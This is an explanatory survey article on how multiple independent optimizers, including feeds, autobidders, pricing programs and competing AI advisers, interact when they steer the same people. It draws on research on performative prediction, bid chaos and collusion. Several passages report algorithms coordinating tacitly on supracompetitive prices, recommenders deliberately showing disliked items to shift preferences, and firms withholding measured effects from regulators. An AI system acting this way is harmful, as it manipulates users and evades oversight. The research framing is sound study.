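# What happens when several independent AI systems steer the same people

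## What it means for several AI systems to steer the same people

Internet users spend much of the day exposed to automated systems that belong to different companies. A video app picks a person's next clip, advertising software estimates what their attention is worth to a shoe shop, and a pricing program sets the price they would pay for the shoes. Each company builds and tests its own system and usually can't see inside the others. But the systems affect the same people, so one system's effects on them, or on the market around them, show up in another system's data. Economists, computer scientists and financial regulators have each studied parts of this interaction, mostly under different names.

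An *optimizer* is a system that automatically and repeatedly adjusts its actions to raise a measured target such as profit, clicks or time spent. This definition is deliberately broad and includes both large neural networks and some very simple software. A *shared population* is a group of people with more than one optimizer acting on their attention, choices or beliefs.

### A feed, a bidder and a pricing program

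A recommender feed is the first optimizer most people meet. According to Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, the company's software gathers videos that might suit a person and uses a lightweight model to cut the pool to about 1,000. It then predicts what the person would do with them, scores the top 200 and sorts them. The predictions include how likely the person is to share a video, hide it, or watch it for more than 30 seconds. They are based on the person's recent behaviour, including which videos the person left within three seconds. Whatever the person watches next becomes input for later rankings.

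These systems usually optimize a blend of measures. Meta also surveys people about whether a post was "worth your time" and trains predictions on the answers. The social network X combines the probabilities of 15 actions, including blocks and reports, into a weighted score, according to *X's algorithm source code drops*, an article on the trade news site PPC Land. It is therefore too crude to say that such a system maximizes clicks, but it still optimizes a measured target. Meta says a different system supplies the ads in the video feed, so two systems can be optimizing what appears on a single screen.

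That other system is typically an auction, which an advertising platform runs each time it has space to show one person one advertisement. In the common arrangement that *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* (2026) sets out, the highest bidder wins the view and the runner-up's bid sets the price. Thousands of advertisers contend for the same views, far too fast for anyone to bid by hand, so an *autobidder* does it: software that bids for an advertiser within a budget or a required return on spending. *Auto-bidding under Return-on-Spend Constraints with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gives the task for a single bidder, over a series of auctions numbered t, roughly as follows:

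choose bids that make Σ vₜxₜ as large as possible, subject to Σ pₜ ≤ B and Σ vₜxₜ ≥ R · Σ pₜ

Here vₜ is the value of a view to the advertiser, xₜ is 1 if the bid wins and 0 if it loses, pₜ is the payment, B is the budget and R is the required return. Before bidding, the program has only a description of the view. Afterwards it receives the result, the payment and, sometimes much later, the value, for instance when the person buys something. Google's *About Smart Bidding* describes a commercial version that sets a bid in every auction from signals such as device, city, hour and recent browsing. An autobidder's payment pₜ depends on other autobidders' bids, so its data reflect those bids even if it has no explicit information about its rivals.

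Pricing programs can be much simpler. Amazon offers independent sellers rules that keep a price below, equal to or slightly above a competing offer, and Amazon's *Automate pricing* lists other rules that change a price based on recent sales. A rule that only follows a rival's price is a borderline optimizer, because it doesn't measure its own success and the seller did the optimizing once, when choosing the rule.

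### Learning, equilibrium and coordination

More ambitious programs find their own rules. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each, and shifts towards the actions that have brought more. Q-learning is the simple case. The program keeps a table with one entry for every pair of situation and action, and each entry estimates the total reward that will follow. After every move it updates one entry:

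new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (reward + γ × best entry in the next situation)

The number α sets how fast new experience overwrites old, and γ sets how much weight future rewards get. For a shop, the situation might be yesterday's prices, the action today's price and the reward today's profit. The program mostly takes the action with the best entry and occasionally tries another at random.

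When a program learns alone, this procedure is guaranteed to arrive at the best policy under modest conditions. That guarantee does not hold when several programs learn at once. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, that the same rule can then go round in cycles. Each learner is part of the others' environment, so the values that each table estimates keep changing.

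Such programs could settle at a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices, one for each party, from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two bakers sell the same loaf, which costs each of them 2 dollars to make, and 100 customers a day buy from whoever is cheaper. If both charge 3 dollars, they split the customers and earn 50 dollars each. A baker who drops the price to 2.99 gets every customer and earns 99 dollars. The other baker has the same incentive, so they keep undercutting each other until the price is within a cent or two of cost, where neither can gain by changing price alone. Nothing in the definition guarantees that learning programs will reach an equilibrium, or that the outcome will be good for anyone.

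If the bakers compete every morning for years, each may expect a price cut today to bring a price cut from the other tomorrow. Cutting the price would then earn a baker 99 dollars once but end the 50 dollars a day, so both may stay at 3 dollars without communicating. Economists call 3 dollars a *supracompetitive price*, a price above the level that competing sellers would reach if each acted only for itself in a single round. Keeping the price there in this way is *tacit coordination*, in which independent parties, here independent systems, arrive at a mutually profitable pattern without an agreement or messages between them.

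A *feedback loop* exists when a system's output returns as part of its input. Some loops dampen change, as a thermostat does, and others amplify it, as a microphone does when it is too close to its own loudspeaker.

### Three kinds of coupling

*Coupling* means that one optimizer's actions change another's data or results, directly or through the people they both steer. The three kinds of coupling differ in how easily an outsider could detect them.

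Some systems react to each other's visible actions, such as prices, bids and trades. Two hotels on one street may each run software that checks the other's room rate on a booking site every hour and adjusts its own. A traveller who compares the two rates at noon and again at six sees the result. Because the rates are public, outsiders can track how the systems affect each other, and hiding the rates would end that interaction.

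Some systems that steer the same people draw on the same limited time or money. If someone has one free hour after dinner, a video app and a game cannot both have all of it, and field studies can measure how time shifts between apps when one becomes unavailable. This can happen even if neither system has any information about the other. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which several power companies each control their customers' appliances. Each company calculates that it should switch everything on in the early hours of the morning, when demand is low. If they all choose the same hour, demand spikes. Keeping their plans secret from each other does not prevent this and may well make it worse.

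The remaining kind of coupling occurs when one system changes people's habits or beliefs and the other systems then learn from those changes. A person who spends a month on an app of ten-second clips may get used to giving any video only a few seconds before moving on. Facebook Video's ranking counts the videos that a person left within three seconds, so it would treat a habit formed on another company's app as evidence of the person's taste. Researchers study a single-system version of this as *performative prediction*, learning in which deploying a model changes the population that the model is trained on. This coupling is the hardest to establish because habits change slowly and for many reasons, and showing that one app caused the change requires a comparison with similar people who did not use it.

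Real systems combine all of these. Google says its autobidder considers how an advertiser's prices compare with those of others in the same auctions, which means it reacts to their visible actions. For some advertisements it also considers which other sites a person has visited, and those visits are a trace of what other companies' systems have already done. The bidders also compete for a limited number of views, so when one wins an auction, the others lose it.

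### The textbook that reached 23.7 million dollars

A clear example of coupling involves no learning. In the spring of 2011, a researcher in the lab of Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, went to Amazon to buy Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, a developmental biology text from 1992. Used copies started at $35.54, and the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

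Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, tells how he kept reloading the page until he had worked out both sellers' rules. Once a day the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of the seller bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook reset its own to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. One full round therefore multiplies bordeebook's price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

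which is growth of almost 27 per cent a day, or a doubling about every three days. After n days the price is the starting price times 1.2684 to the power n. From an ordinary 135 dollars, that takes 51 days to pass 23 million.

Later accounts disagree on the first multiplier. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) agrees with Eisen, while Chiodo and Müller give 0.9963. Eisen's own observations can settle the matter. Starting from the lower price on the first day and applying his two rules in turn gives these figures:

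| Round | profnath (dollars) | bordeebook (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| First sighting | 1,730,046 | 2,198,177 |
| One round later | 2,194,440 | 2,788,232 |
| Two rounds later | 2,783,492 | 3,536,674 |

On his second day of watching, Eisen found both copies priced at nearly $2.8 million, within $5,000 of each other. The price of the more expensive one then jumped to $3,536,675.57. The calculation is off by less than two dollars. With 0.9963, it would be off by about $14,000.

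Neither rule is faulty alone. Against a human seller who asks a steady $40, profnath's rule would set a price of $39.93 and keep it there, making its copy the cheapest by a few cents. Bordeebook's rule would set a price of $50.82. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book and meant to buy one from a competitor if an order came in, trusting its many good ratings to attract buyers at a higher price. That is a sensible business, since the markup covers the purchase. The problem arises only when the rules respond to each other. Prices then rise without limit if the product of the two multipliers is above 1, and sink towards zero if it is below 1, as when two sellers undercut each other. Both rules would leave prices unchanged only if both prices were zero.

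An upper price limit would have changed only where the spiral stopped. Eisen remarks on the missing sanity check, and one could argue that any competent pricing program has such a limit. With a ceiling of 500 dollars on bordeebook's rule, the two copies would have ended up at 500 and 499.15 dollars, still far from any price that either seller had in mind and much less likely to be noticed.

The price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's program cut its price to $134.97. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that arises through interaction and cannot be deduced from any single component. The fly book's price spiral fits this definition because testing profnath's rule by itself would not have revealed it, though anyone who had both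 rules could have found it with simple arithmetic.

### Four questions, and where they sit among multi-agent risks

Hammond and colleagues sort the dangers of interacting AI systems by failure mode and by risk factor. The three failure modes depend on the agents' goals. Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal, conflict is failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ, and collusion is cooperation where people would prefer competition. Seven risk factors can cause them: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, commitment and trust problems, emergent agency, and security weaknesses. Rival companies' optimizers seldom share a goal, so miscoordination in this sense matters little for them, and four other questions matter much more.

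The combined influence of several AI systems may settle, or it may be unstable, swinging back and forth or growing unchecked. This instability falls under what Hammond and colleagues call destabilising dynamics, which include feedback loops, cycles, chaos and abrupt transitions. Their main case is the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs amplified a plunge in US share prices. Instability can also be slow. Darius and colleagues count slow erosion as a systemic risk alongside sudden collapse, with social media and political polarization as their example. A slow drift in the people being steered would be easy to mistake for stability.

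Tacit coordination between the systems belongs under collusion. Lawyers and economists separate explicit from tacit collusion by whether the parties communicate, but Hammond and colleagues warn that this distinction may not hold for programs whose signals look nothing like human messages. Intent is also hard to attribute to a simple trading algorithm. They mention the fly book under collusion too, which is a stretch because neither seller earns anything from a price at which nobody buys.

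A company that runs an AI system may have measured what the system does to people and kept the result from users, competitors and regulators. Hammond and colleagues' closest heading is information asymmetries, but the fit is loose because that section is mostly about agents that withhold information from or mislead one another, and much less about the firms that run them.

*System-level monitoring* means observing the joint behaviour of all the optimizers acting on a population, rather than auditing each one alone. The classification lists monitoring among the remedies and gives system-level monitoring no category of its own, but the lack of such monitoring is central to Chiodo and Müller's argument. No comprehensive register of deployed algorithms exists, so a developer cannot find out what else is running in the same market. Eisen could work out what was happening in the market for one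 book because there were two sellers and both posted their prices to the cent. The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems, from 45 pairs among ten systems to 190 among twenty, and Chiodo and Müller take this as a reason to limit how many are deployed. Most of those pairs will never affect the same person or the same price, but without a register nobody can tell which ones do.

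## Mathematical models of joint learning: settling, cycling and chaos

Nobody has a list of all the systems at work in a real market, but a modeller specifies every system in a mathematical model. That makes it possible to prove what the modelled systems will do together. The modeller also has to invent the people, usually as a few numbers, so such models can show what joint learning can lead to, and under which conditions, but not how often those outcomes occur in real markets.

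### Learning from people who respond

Juan Perdomo and three colleagues introduced performative prediction in 2020 as a theory of a single learner. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose choice of credit model changes what applicants report about themselves. The bank then trains its next model on the altered applications.

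Write θ for a model's settings, and L(θ | θ′) for the average loss (a measure of error) of model θ on the population that model θ′ produces. There are then two different senses in which a model θ* can be the best available:

performatively stable: L(θ* | θ*) ≤ L(θ | θ*) for every θ

performatively optimal: L(θ* | θ*) ≤ L(θ | θ) for every θ

A bank's model is stable if retraining it on the bank's current applicants produces the same model. It is optimal if no other model would have a lower loss once applicants had responded to the change. The two usually differ, and Farina and Perdomo point to worst cases in which the stable model has the highest loss of all.

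*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends this to several companies. In one example, a city has several navigation apps. Each app forecasts travel times, drivers use the forecasts to choose routes, and all the apps learn from the resulting traffic. Company i has a model xᵢ, and its data depend on all the models x₁, …, xₙ.

The list is performatively stable if no company could lower its loss by changing its own model while the data stay as they are. It is a Nash equilibrium if no company could lower its loss by changing its own model when the data shift in response. Narang and colleagues show the difference by splitting the slope of company i's loss into two parts:

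slope = Pᵢ + Qᵢ

Pᵢ is the effect of changing the model while the data stay fixed, and Qᵢ is the effect through the population's response. Every Pᵢ is zero at a stable point, while every sum Pᵢ + Qᵢ is zero at a Nash equilibrium (leaving aside models at the limit of their permitted range). A company that just retrains on the data it receives ignores Qᵢ, so repeated retraining can settle only at a stable point.

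It is certain to settle if

ρ = √( Σ (βᵢγᵢ / α)² ) < 1

Here γᵢ is how far company i's data move when the models change by one unit, βᵢ is how much that movement changes the slope of the company's loss, and α is how sharply losses curve upwards around their minimum. Each round of retraining then shrinks the distance to the stable point to at most ρ times its previous value. Roughly, the condition holds when people respond weakly enough to the models and the companies' losses curve sharply enough. The sum runs over all the companies, so each additional one makes the condition harder to meet.

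Narang and colleagues assume that companies know each other's models, arguing that if the population can respond to a model, so can a rival. This is doubtful for feeds, because their users respond to what they see without knowing the model. But plain retraining doesn't require the assumption if each company's loss depends only on its own model and data.

### Two platforms, one population

A small example shows what a second learner can do. Let the state s of a population be how keen people are on very short videos, and let x₁ and x₂ be how strongly two platforms promote them. People respond according to

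s = 1 + b(x₁ + x₂)

and after each round both platforms reset their x to the s they have just observed. A positive b describes people who get used to what they see, and a negative b describes people who tire of it. Both platforms start at zero. For comparison, one platform alone faces s = 1 + bx.

| b | Platforms | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | one | 1 | 1.6 | 1.96 | 2.176 | settles at 2.5 |
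| 0.6 | two | 1 | 2.2 | 3.64 | 5.368 | grows without limit |
| −0.6 | one | 1 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.544 | settles at 0.625 |
| −0.6 | two | 1 | −0.2 | 1.24 | −0.488 | swings ever wider |

With one platform, each change is 0.6 times the size of the last, so the changes die out, but with two the factor is 1.2 and they grow. The software and the public's sensitivity to each platform are the same in all four rows. An auditor who tested either platform alone would correctly find that it settles within a few rounds.

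If the loss is the squared gap between x and s, Narang and colleagues' ρ is 2|b| for the two platforms here and n|b| for n platforms. Nine platforms therefore settle when the influence is 0.1, but adding a tenth platform stops them from settling.

The example puts no limit on s, whereas a real day has 24 hours, so real growth would stop at some ceiling and real swings would become a steady alternation between two limits. It also assumes that people all respond immediately and in the same way, and that they can't leave one platform for the other. Finally, it has both platforms update at the same moment and move all the way to the new value. If they take turns, or move only halfway each time, the swings at b = −0.6 die out. The runaway growth at b = 0.6 survives both changes, and moving halfway only slows it from a factor of 1.2 per round to 1.1. More cautious updates by each company can therefore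 stop overshooting, but not growth that comes from all of them pushing people the same way.

One could also change what the platforms minimize. Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, object that β and γ are practically unknowable, since companies don't know how their populations respond. Their method instead measures how far each company's loss slope moves from one retraining to the next, then makes the losses steep enough to outweigh those movements. In the example, adding a penalty of 0.5x² to each platform's squared error is enough. With b = 0.6, the two platforms then settle at x = 3.33, but the population is at 5, so the penalty that stabilizes them also makes them permanently underestimate it. The steepness the method requires also depends on the combined sensitivities of all the companies,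 which no single company can measure from its own data.

The example also doesn't show the difference between a stable point and a Nash equilibrium, because a platform that only wants to match s makes no error at either. Suppose instead that each platform also profits from people's keenness, so that its loss is (x − s)² − 3s, and let b be 0.25. Retraining takes s as given, so the second term has no effect and both platforms settle at x = 2, with the population also at 2. Companies that take their own influence into account end up at x = 3, with the population at 2.5, because promoting short videos beyond what people currently want makes people want more of them. Narang and colleagues expect the Nash equilibrium to become the more natural description as learning systems start to take their own effects into account. They note that it is an open question how either the stable point or the Nash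 equilibrium compares with what would be best overall.

### Stable on average

Farina and Perdomo drop the condition on ρ altogether. Their result concerns learners with *no regret*. A learner's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model it could have used throughout:

regret = Σ ℓₜ(θₜ) − min over θ of Σ ℓₜ(θ)

where θₜ is the model in round t and ℓₜ is the loss function for that round's data. A learner has no regret if this total grows more slowly than T, so that the average per round shrinks towards zero. Many standard methods qualify. Gradient descent, which nudges a model's settings in whichever direction lowers the latest loss, has a regret that grows no faster than √T when the losses are convex (bowl-shaped) and the step sizes suit.

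Farina and Perdomo consider several companies that learn at once, each with no regret and bounded losses. They prove that choosing a past round at random and using every company's model from that round gives a performatively stable mixture, up to an error equal to the largest average regret. Their theorem is far more general than the earlier condition because it holds however people respond and for any number of companies. Beyond ρ = 1, finding a single stable model can be intractable even for one learner, and such a model may not exist if people respond abruptly.

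"Stable" means less here than it may suggest. One of Farina and Perdomo's examples, which has a single learner, is a good test of the term. It can be pictured as a traffic app that predicts how full a road will be, from 0 to 1. If the prediction is above one half, drivers stay away and the road is empty. Otherwise they all take it and it is full.

An app that retrains only on yesterday's traffic predicts 0, 1, 0, 1 and is completely wrong every day, with a squared error of 1. A constant prediction of ½ would have had an error of ¼, so the app has regret and the theorem doesn't apply. If the app instead retrains on its whole history, starting from a prediction of 1, its predictions run 1, 0, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗, ½, 4/7 and converge to ½. Regret per day goes to zero, and the mixture is stable, as the theorem guarantees. But the road is empty, full, full, empty, full, empty, full, empty, and keeps alternating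 forever.

So the app settles without the drivers settling. A mixture over past rounds can include any amount of cycling, as long as no single fixed model would have done better on the data that the cycling produced. This comparison holds the data fixed, so it ignores how a fixed model would have changed them. With several companies, the mixture is over joint rounds, so to use it they would all have to draw the same past round. Rivals have no obvious way to arrange that.

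Farina and Perdomo say their result explains why common learning procedures don't produce runaway feedback loops. This holds for a company's wish to replace its model, which does fade, but it is less reassuring for the people the model affects. Determining whether routes oscillate in real traffic requires field evidence.

### Autobidders that settle, circle or never repeat

Autobidders don't fit neatly into no-regret theory, because they have to satisfy a spending rule as well as maximize an objective. In *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (2024), Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues at Google model them as a dynamical system. They specify how each bid changes from moment to moment and track how the bids develop over time.

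If we divide all values by the required return R, the return-on-spend rule requires a bidder's total value to be at least its total payment. The difference between the two is the bidder's slack, U. Each bidder multiplies all its values by a single multiplier, m, and bids the results.

In one of the paper's examples, a bidder that bids its true values (m = 1) wins two views worth 8 in total and pays 7, which leaves a slack of 1. Raising m to 7/6 wins a third view, worth 7, at a price of 8. The bidder has now paid 15 for 15 of value, so no slack remains. Overpaying for the third view is correct under the rule because the bidder aims to get as much value as possible, and the slack from the first two views covers the extra 1.

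The update follows directly. If there is slack, raise the multiplier, and if the rule is broken, lower it:

dmᵢ/dt = Uᵢ(m₁, …, mₙ)

Engineers use much the same controller for heating. It works well for one bidder facing fixed prices. Even when rivals change their bids, the rule holds on average over time as long as the multipliers stay bounded. But the highest bidder pays the runner-up's bid, so each bidder's multiplier sets prices for the others.

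In a simple example, two shops bid for two advertising views, and each values its favourite view at 2 and the other at 1. If both multipliers are exactly 2, each shop pays 2 for a view worth 2 and nothing changes. If the first shop's multiplier is slightly higher, the second shop pays slightly too much and lowers its bids. The first shop then pays less for its view than the view is worth to it, so it bids higher still. It ends up winning both views, paying 3 for a pair it values at 3, and the other shop gets nothing. The system has two resting states of this kind, and a tiny difference at the start decides between them. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that two bidders always settle if their multipliers stay bounded and each view matters very little.

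With three shops in a ring, that guarantee fails. Each shop's favourite view is also the second choice of the shop before it, and that shop's bid sets the price. When shop A bids more, B's favourite becomes more expensive and B cuts back. C's favourite then gets cheaper and C bids more, which raises the price A pays. A then cuts back, and the sequence repeats with increases and cuts swapped. In the researchers' simulations, the three multipliers fall into the same repeating cycle from different starting points.

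The outcome depends on whether the number of bidders is odd or even, because each step around the ring reverses the direction of the push. In an odd ring the push returns to its origin reversed and the bids oscillate, whereas in an even ring it returns reinforced and the bidders lock into alternating high and low multipliers. Simulations with four and five bidders confirm this. With nine bidders, in three linked rings of three, the motion becomes *quasi-periodic*, meaning that it combines two rhythms whose ratio is irrational, so it stays orderly but never exactly repeats.

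The auction's payment rule also affects whether bids settle. The researchers prove that if winners pay their own bid, every multiplier converges to 1 in any market. They also simulated mixtures of this rule and one in which winners pay the runner-up's price. In the one market they tested, made of linked rings, the bids settled once the weight on the runner-up's price fell below about 0.85. An auctioneer could therefore stabilize such a market without changing any bidder's software. However, the proof assumes that bidders keep using a single multiplier, which may be a poor strategy when they pay their own bids. Researchers have observed bid cycles in real advertising auctions, but these simulated markets were built to oscillate, so they don't show how common such cycles are.

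Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) show in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* that autobidders can behave chaotically. A chaotic system follows fixed rules with no randomness, but tiny differences in its starting point grow exponentially until its behaviour can't be predicted. Because chaos is hard to prove from scratch, they show that autobidders can imitate Chua's circuit, a simple electronic circuit already known to be chaotic, whose voltages move around two centres forever without repeating.

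The main obstacle is that bidders mostly push each other down, by raising prices, whereas the circuit also needs parts that push each other up. The solution is a helper bidder whose multiplier m̄ mirrors that of another bidder:

dm̄/dt = λ(3 − m − m̄)

If λ is large, m̄ stays very close to 3 − m. When m rises, the helper m̄ therefore falls and pushes down less on a third bidder that competes with it, so the net effect of m on that bidder is upward. A carefully chosen spread of minimum prices supplies the circuit's one nonlinear part.

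Anagnostides and colleagues prove that groups of autobidders can imitate the circuit's rules of motion as closely as one likes. Small errors in the rules could in principle change the long-run behaviour, so the claim that the imitation is also chaotic rests on numerical checks, which support it well. With λ at 100, a small gap between two runs grows tenfold about every 16 units of time. A second test, of the geometry of the motion, also indicates chaos, but only for a much larger λ.

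For bidders that update in separate steps, the proof of chaos is complete and the market is much simpler. The two shops are back in their symmetrical market and start with equal multipliers, and each update multiplies m by exp(η(2 − m)), where η is the step size. When η is below 1, multipliers that start near 2 settle there. At about η = 1.1, they alternate between 1 and 3. The proof of chaos applies from about η = 1.61. This chaos depends on large steps and an identical start, and forbidding multipliers below 1, which no sensible bidder would use, turns it into a regular alternation between two values. The imitation of Chua's circuit needs neither large steps nor multipliers below 1, but it needs a market designed for the purpose.

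Advertisers as a group may not lose much if bids never settle. Anagnostides and colleagues cite two papers, by Gaitonde and co-authors in 2023 and Lucier and co-authors in 2024, which prove that under certain closely related bidding methods the advertisers' total welfare is at least half of the best possible, even if bids don't converge. (The measure, liquid welfare, counts an advertiser's value only up to what it is able to pay.) In the chaotic market of the two shops, average welfare and revenue in simulations match those of the settled state. But in another example from Anagnostides and colleagues, with one bidder and a range of minimum prices, both fall far below the settled level once chaos sets in. The guarantee of one half applies only to particular update methods, not to every autobidder that follows a return-on-spend rule.

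Welfare in all these results means the value that advertisers receive, and the models include the people who see the advertisements only as views for sale. What any one person sees could therefore change unpredictably from hour to hour without reducing welfare as these theorems define it.

### When people choose among services

People can also leave a service that suits them badly. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) model a population of groups with fixed tastes. Each group shifts its time towards the services that predict its tastes best, and each service retrains on its current users. They suggest the same could happen with chatbots if people take creative tasks to one language model and homework to another, and each model then improves at what it already does well.

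The central quantity is the total risk, which is the average prediction error over all groups and services, weighted by how much time each group spends on each service. It falls when people move to a better service and when a service retrains to fit its users. Because it never rises, the system can't run away as the two platforms did. Apart from fragile ties, every stable state is segmented, with each group using a single service.

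Segmentation can get stuck in a bad arrangement. One of the paper's examples, with numbers filled in, has three groups. Two of them, each 45 per cent of the population, have ideal settings of 0 and 1, and the third, the remaining 10 per cent, has an ideal of 4. Error is the squared distance between a group's ideal and the setting of the service it uses.

| Arrangement | Group at 0 | Group at 1 | Group at 4 | Average error |
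|---|---|---|---|---|
| One service for all | 0.72 | 0.02 | 9.92 | 1.33 |
| Two services, the groups at 1 and 4 sharing | 0 | 0.30 | 6.02 | 0.74 |
| Two services, the groups at 0 and 1 sharing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.23 |

Both two-service arrangements are stable. In the worse one, the group at 1 would have a higher error if it switched to the service tuned to 0, so it stays, and the small group at 4 keeps an error of 6.02. Finding the best arrangement is the same problem as sorting data points into clusters, which is computationally hard in general, so there is no reason to expect self-interested services and users to find it. Even so, the average error in the worse arrangement is only a little over half that of a single service.

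The group at 1 is worse off with two services than with one, whichever arrangement the services reach. Dean and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulation with 50 groups, where they repeatedly split services in two. Total error fell as the number of services grew, but some groups' errors rose. In another simulation, using Californian census data, three services predicted commuting times for six racial groups, and each group ended up using a single service. Dean and colleagues say it depends on the application whether this counts as good tailoring or as segregation.

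Using an earlier model, Ginart and co-authors found in 2021 that there is an optimal number of competing predictors, and that having too few or too many can lower the quality users get. Their theory deals with finite samples, whereas Dean and colleagues mostly set aside the limits of data. In practice, each new rival takes users from the others, and with them the data those others need to learn.

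The proof that total risk never rises has a more serious limitation for feeds, because it relies on users choosing services by the same error that the services are trained to reduce. A feed trained to predict clicks may get steadily better at it while its users become less satisfied. If users choose by satisfaction, retraining is not guaranteed to improve what guides their choices. The model also holds each group's tastes fixed, so services cannot change them.

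*Influencing Bandits* (Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir, 2024) models people who both choose a service and are changed by it. A recommender tries to shift a population towards one of two preferences. Each person who arrives prefers item 1 or item 2, and the recommender shows them one of the two. If the person likes the item, the population moves towards preferring it. If not, the population moves towards the other item.

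The best way to promote item 1 is sometimes to show people item 2. Suppose people who prefer item 1 like it 70 per cent of the time and reject item 2 in 90 per cent of cases. Each rejection of item 2 pushes the population towards item 1, so the recommender does better by showing these people item 2.

That policy would be risky if people could go elsewhere. Nadkarni and colleagues therefore add a second recommender with the opposite aim, and let people favour whichever recommender has pleased people of their type more often. They find two outcomes over 1,000 rounds of simulation, depending on how much each type likes each item.

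In the first outcome, one recommender's best policy is to show everyone what they like, which forces its rival to show everyone what they dislike. The first recommender gains most users of both types and moves the population toward the item it promotes, though less than it would have alone. In the second outcome, each recommender shows a single item to everybody, and each type of user gathers at the recommender that shows the item they already prefer. In some of these runs, the recommender promoting item 1 shows item 2 so that users will reject it, and ends up with an audience that mostly prefers item 2.

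These preliminary simulations include only two items and two types of people, and each recommender pursues influence with no regard for its own popularity. Real companies also need to keep their audience. Nadkarni and colleagues ask whether two recommenders that want both influence and users would reach any equilibrium, but they leave the question open.

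## Economic models: when rivalry protects users and when it harms them

In models of joint learning, most systems follow fixed update rules without anticipating what rivals or users will do next. Economists usually assume that companies do anticipate these reactions, and compare how people fare with one company and with several. In models of advice, rivalry can make selfish advisers as useful as an honest one, but in models of attention it can make every service worse.

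### Two lawyers and a judge

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for several systems over one. In its model, a user consults several AI systems, none of which shares her goals, and then acts. Each system scores every combination of her action and the true state of the world, and tries to steer her towards actions that score highly. The user has her own scores, which economists call her utility.

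The condition is that some mixture of the systems' scores comes close to the user's. There must be weights w, none of them negative, and a constant c such that, for every action a and state y,

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

The *convex hull* of the systems' goals is the set of all their weighted averages. The condition is that the user's goals lie in or near this set, where ε is the size of any gap.

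In the paper's smallest example, a judge must convict or acquit a defendant who is guilty with probability 2/3. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer both know whether the defendant is guilty, and each decides in advance what to disclose in each case.

| Verdict | Truth | Judge | Prosecutor | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convict | guilty | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Convict | innocent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Acquit | guilty | 1 | 0 | 1 |
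| Acquit | innocent | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The lawyers' scores add up to the judge's in every row, so ε is zero, even though the prosecutor always wants a conviction and the defence always wants an acquittal.

Suppose each lawyer ignores the other. The prosecutor discloses nothing, because the odds of guilt are two to one and the judge will convict anyway. The defence presents evidence that clears every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. A cleared defendant is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge, who acquits when the odds are even, lets them all go. Her average score is 5/3, the same as if she had convicted everyone without hearing any evidence. If she knew the full truth, it would be 2.

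The prosecutor's average score under this arrangement is only 2/3. It would double if he revealed the truth, because the judge would then convict all the guilty. A prosecutor who takes the defence into account therefore reveals the truth. The same reasoning works in general. If the user is doing worse than she would if she knew the truth, revealing it would raise both her utility and the weighted sum of the systems' scores. That sum can't rise unless at least one system's score does, so that system would gain by revealing the truth, which means the situation was not a Nash equilibrium.

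Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Competition in Persuasion* (2016) shows that adding advisers doesn't always bring out more information. Rivalry can't produce a less informative outcome than collusion if each adviser can add any further information by itself, whatever the others disclose. The two lawyers meet this condition because both know everything. They would not meet it if only the defence knew of a damaging witness, because the prosecutor could not supply that evidence.

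Collina and colleagues likewise assume that all the AI systems have the same information. This is plausible for medical advice based on published research, but much less so for a feed's effects on its own users, which its operator may have measured and its rivals probably have not.

### What the guarantees ask of the user

Collina and colleagues prove three results, which differ in how the user behaves. If an honest system could give her enough information to identify her best action, her utility in every Nash equilibrium is within 2ε of what she would get from a system with exactly her goals.

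A more forgiving version of the theorem covers a user who learns only roughly how good each action is. It assumes that she reports her beliefs honestly in each round of conversation and picks better actions more often, though not always the best one. It also requires her information and the systems' to overlap, so that having one makes the other less useful. With two possible actions and a failure probability of one in ten, the theorem guarantees estimates within 0.1 of the truth only after about 60 trillion rounds of conversation.

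In the remaining result, which is the most practical, the user tries every system, works out which would serve her best on average, and uses only that one. She again ends up within 2ε of what a system with her goals would give her, and the result no longer requires that such a system could lead her to the best action.

A user who consults all the systems has to know how each would respond in any conversation and question them in the best possible way. She also has to start with correct beliefs about how likely each state is and update those beliefs correctly. A user who picks a single system still has to measure accurately how well each would serve her. The systems' behaviour must stay fixed after release, as an AI model's weights do, and the companies must have reached an equilibrium that may be very hard to compute. The economic model also has only one user, or many with identical goals.

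To test whether the convex hull condition is realistic, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini score 1,000 moral scenarios. Its scores under one prompt represented the user, and those under 100 rewordings of that prompt represented imperfectly aligned systems. The best weighted mixture had about 52 per cent less squared error than the best single rewording. For films, with average human ratings as the target, the reduction was about 75 per cent. An unweighted average of the film raters did worse than the best single rater, so the weights matter. Mixtures of nine language models also matched individual people's answers to opinion surveys better than any single model did.

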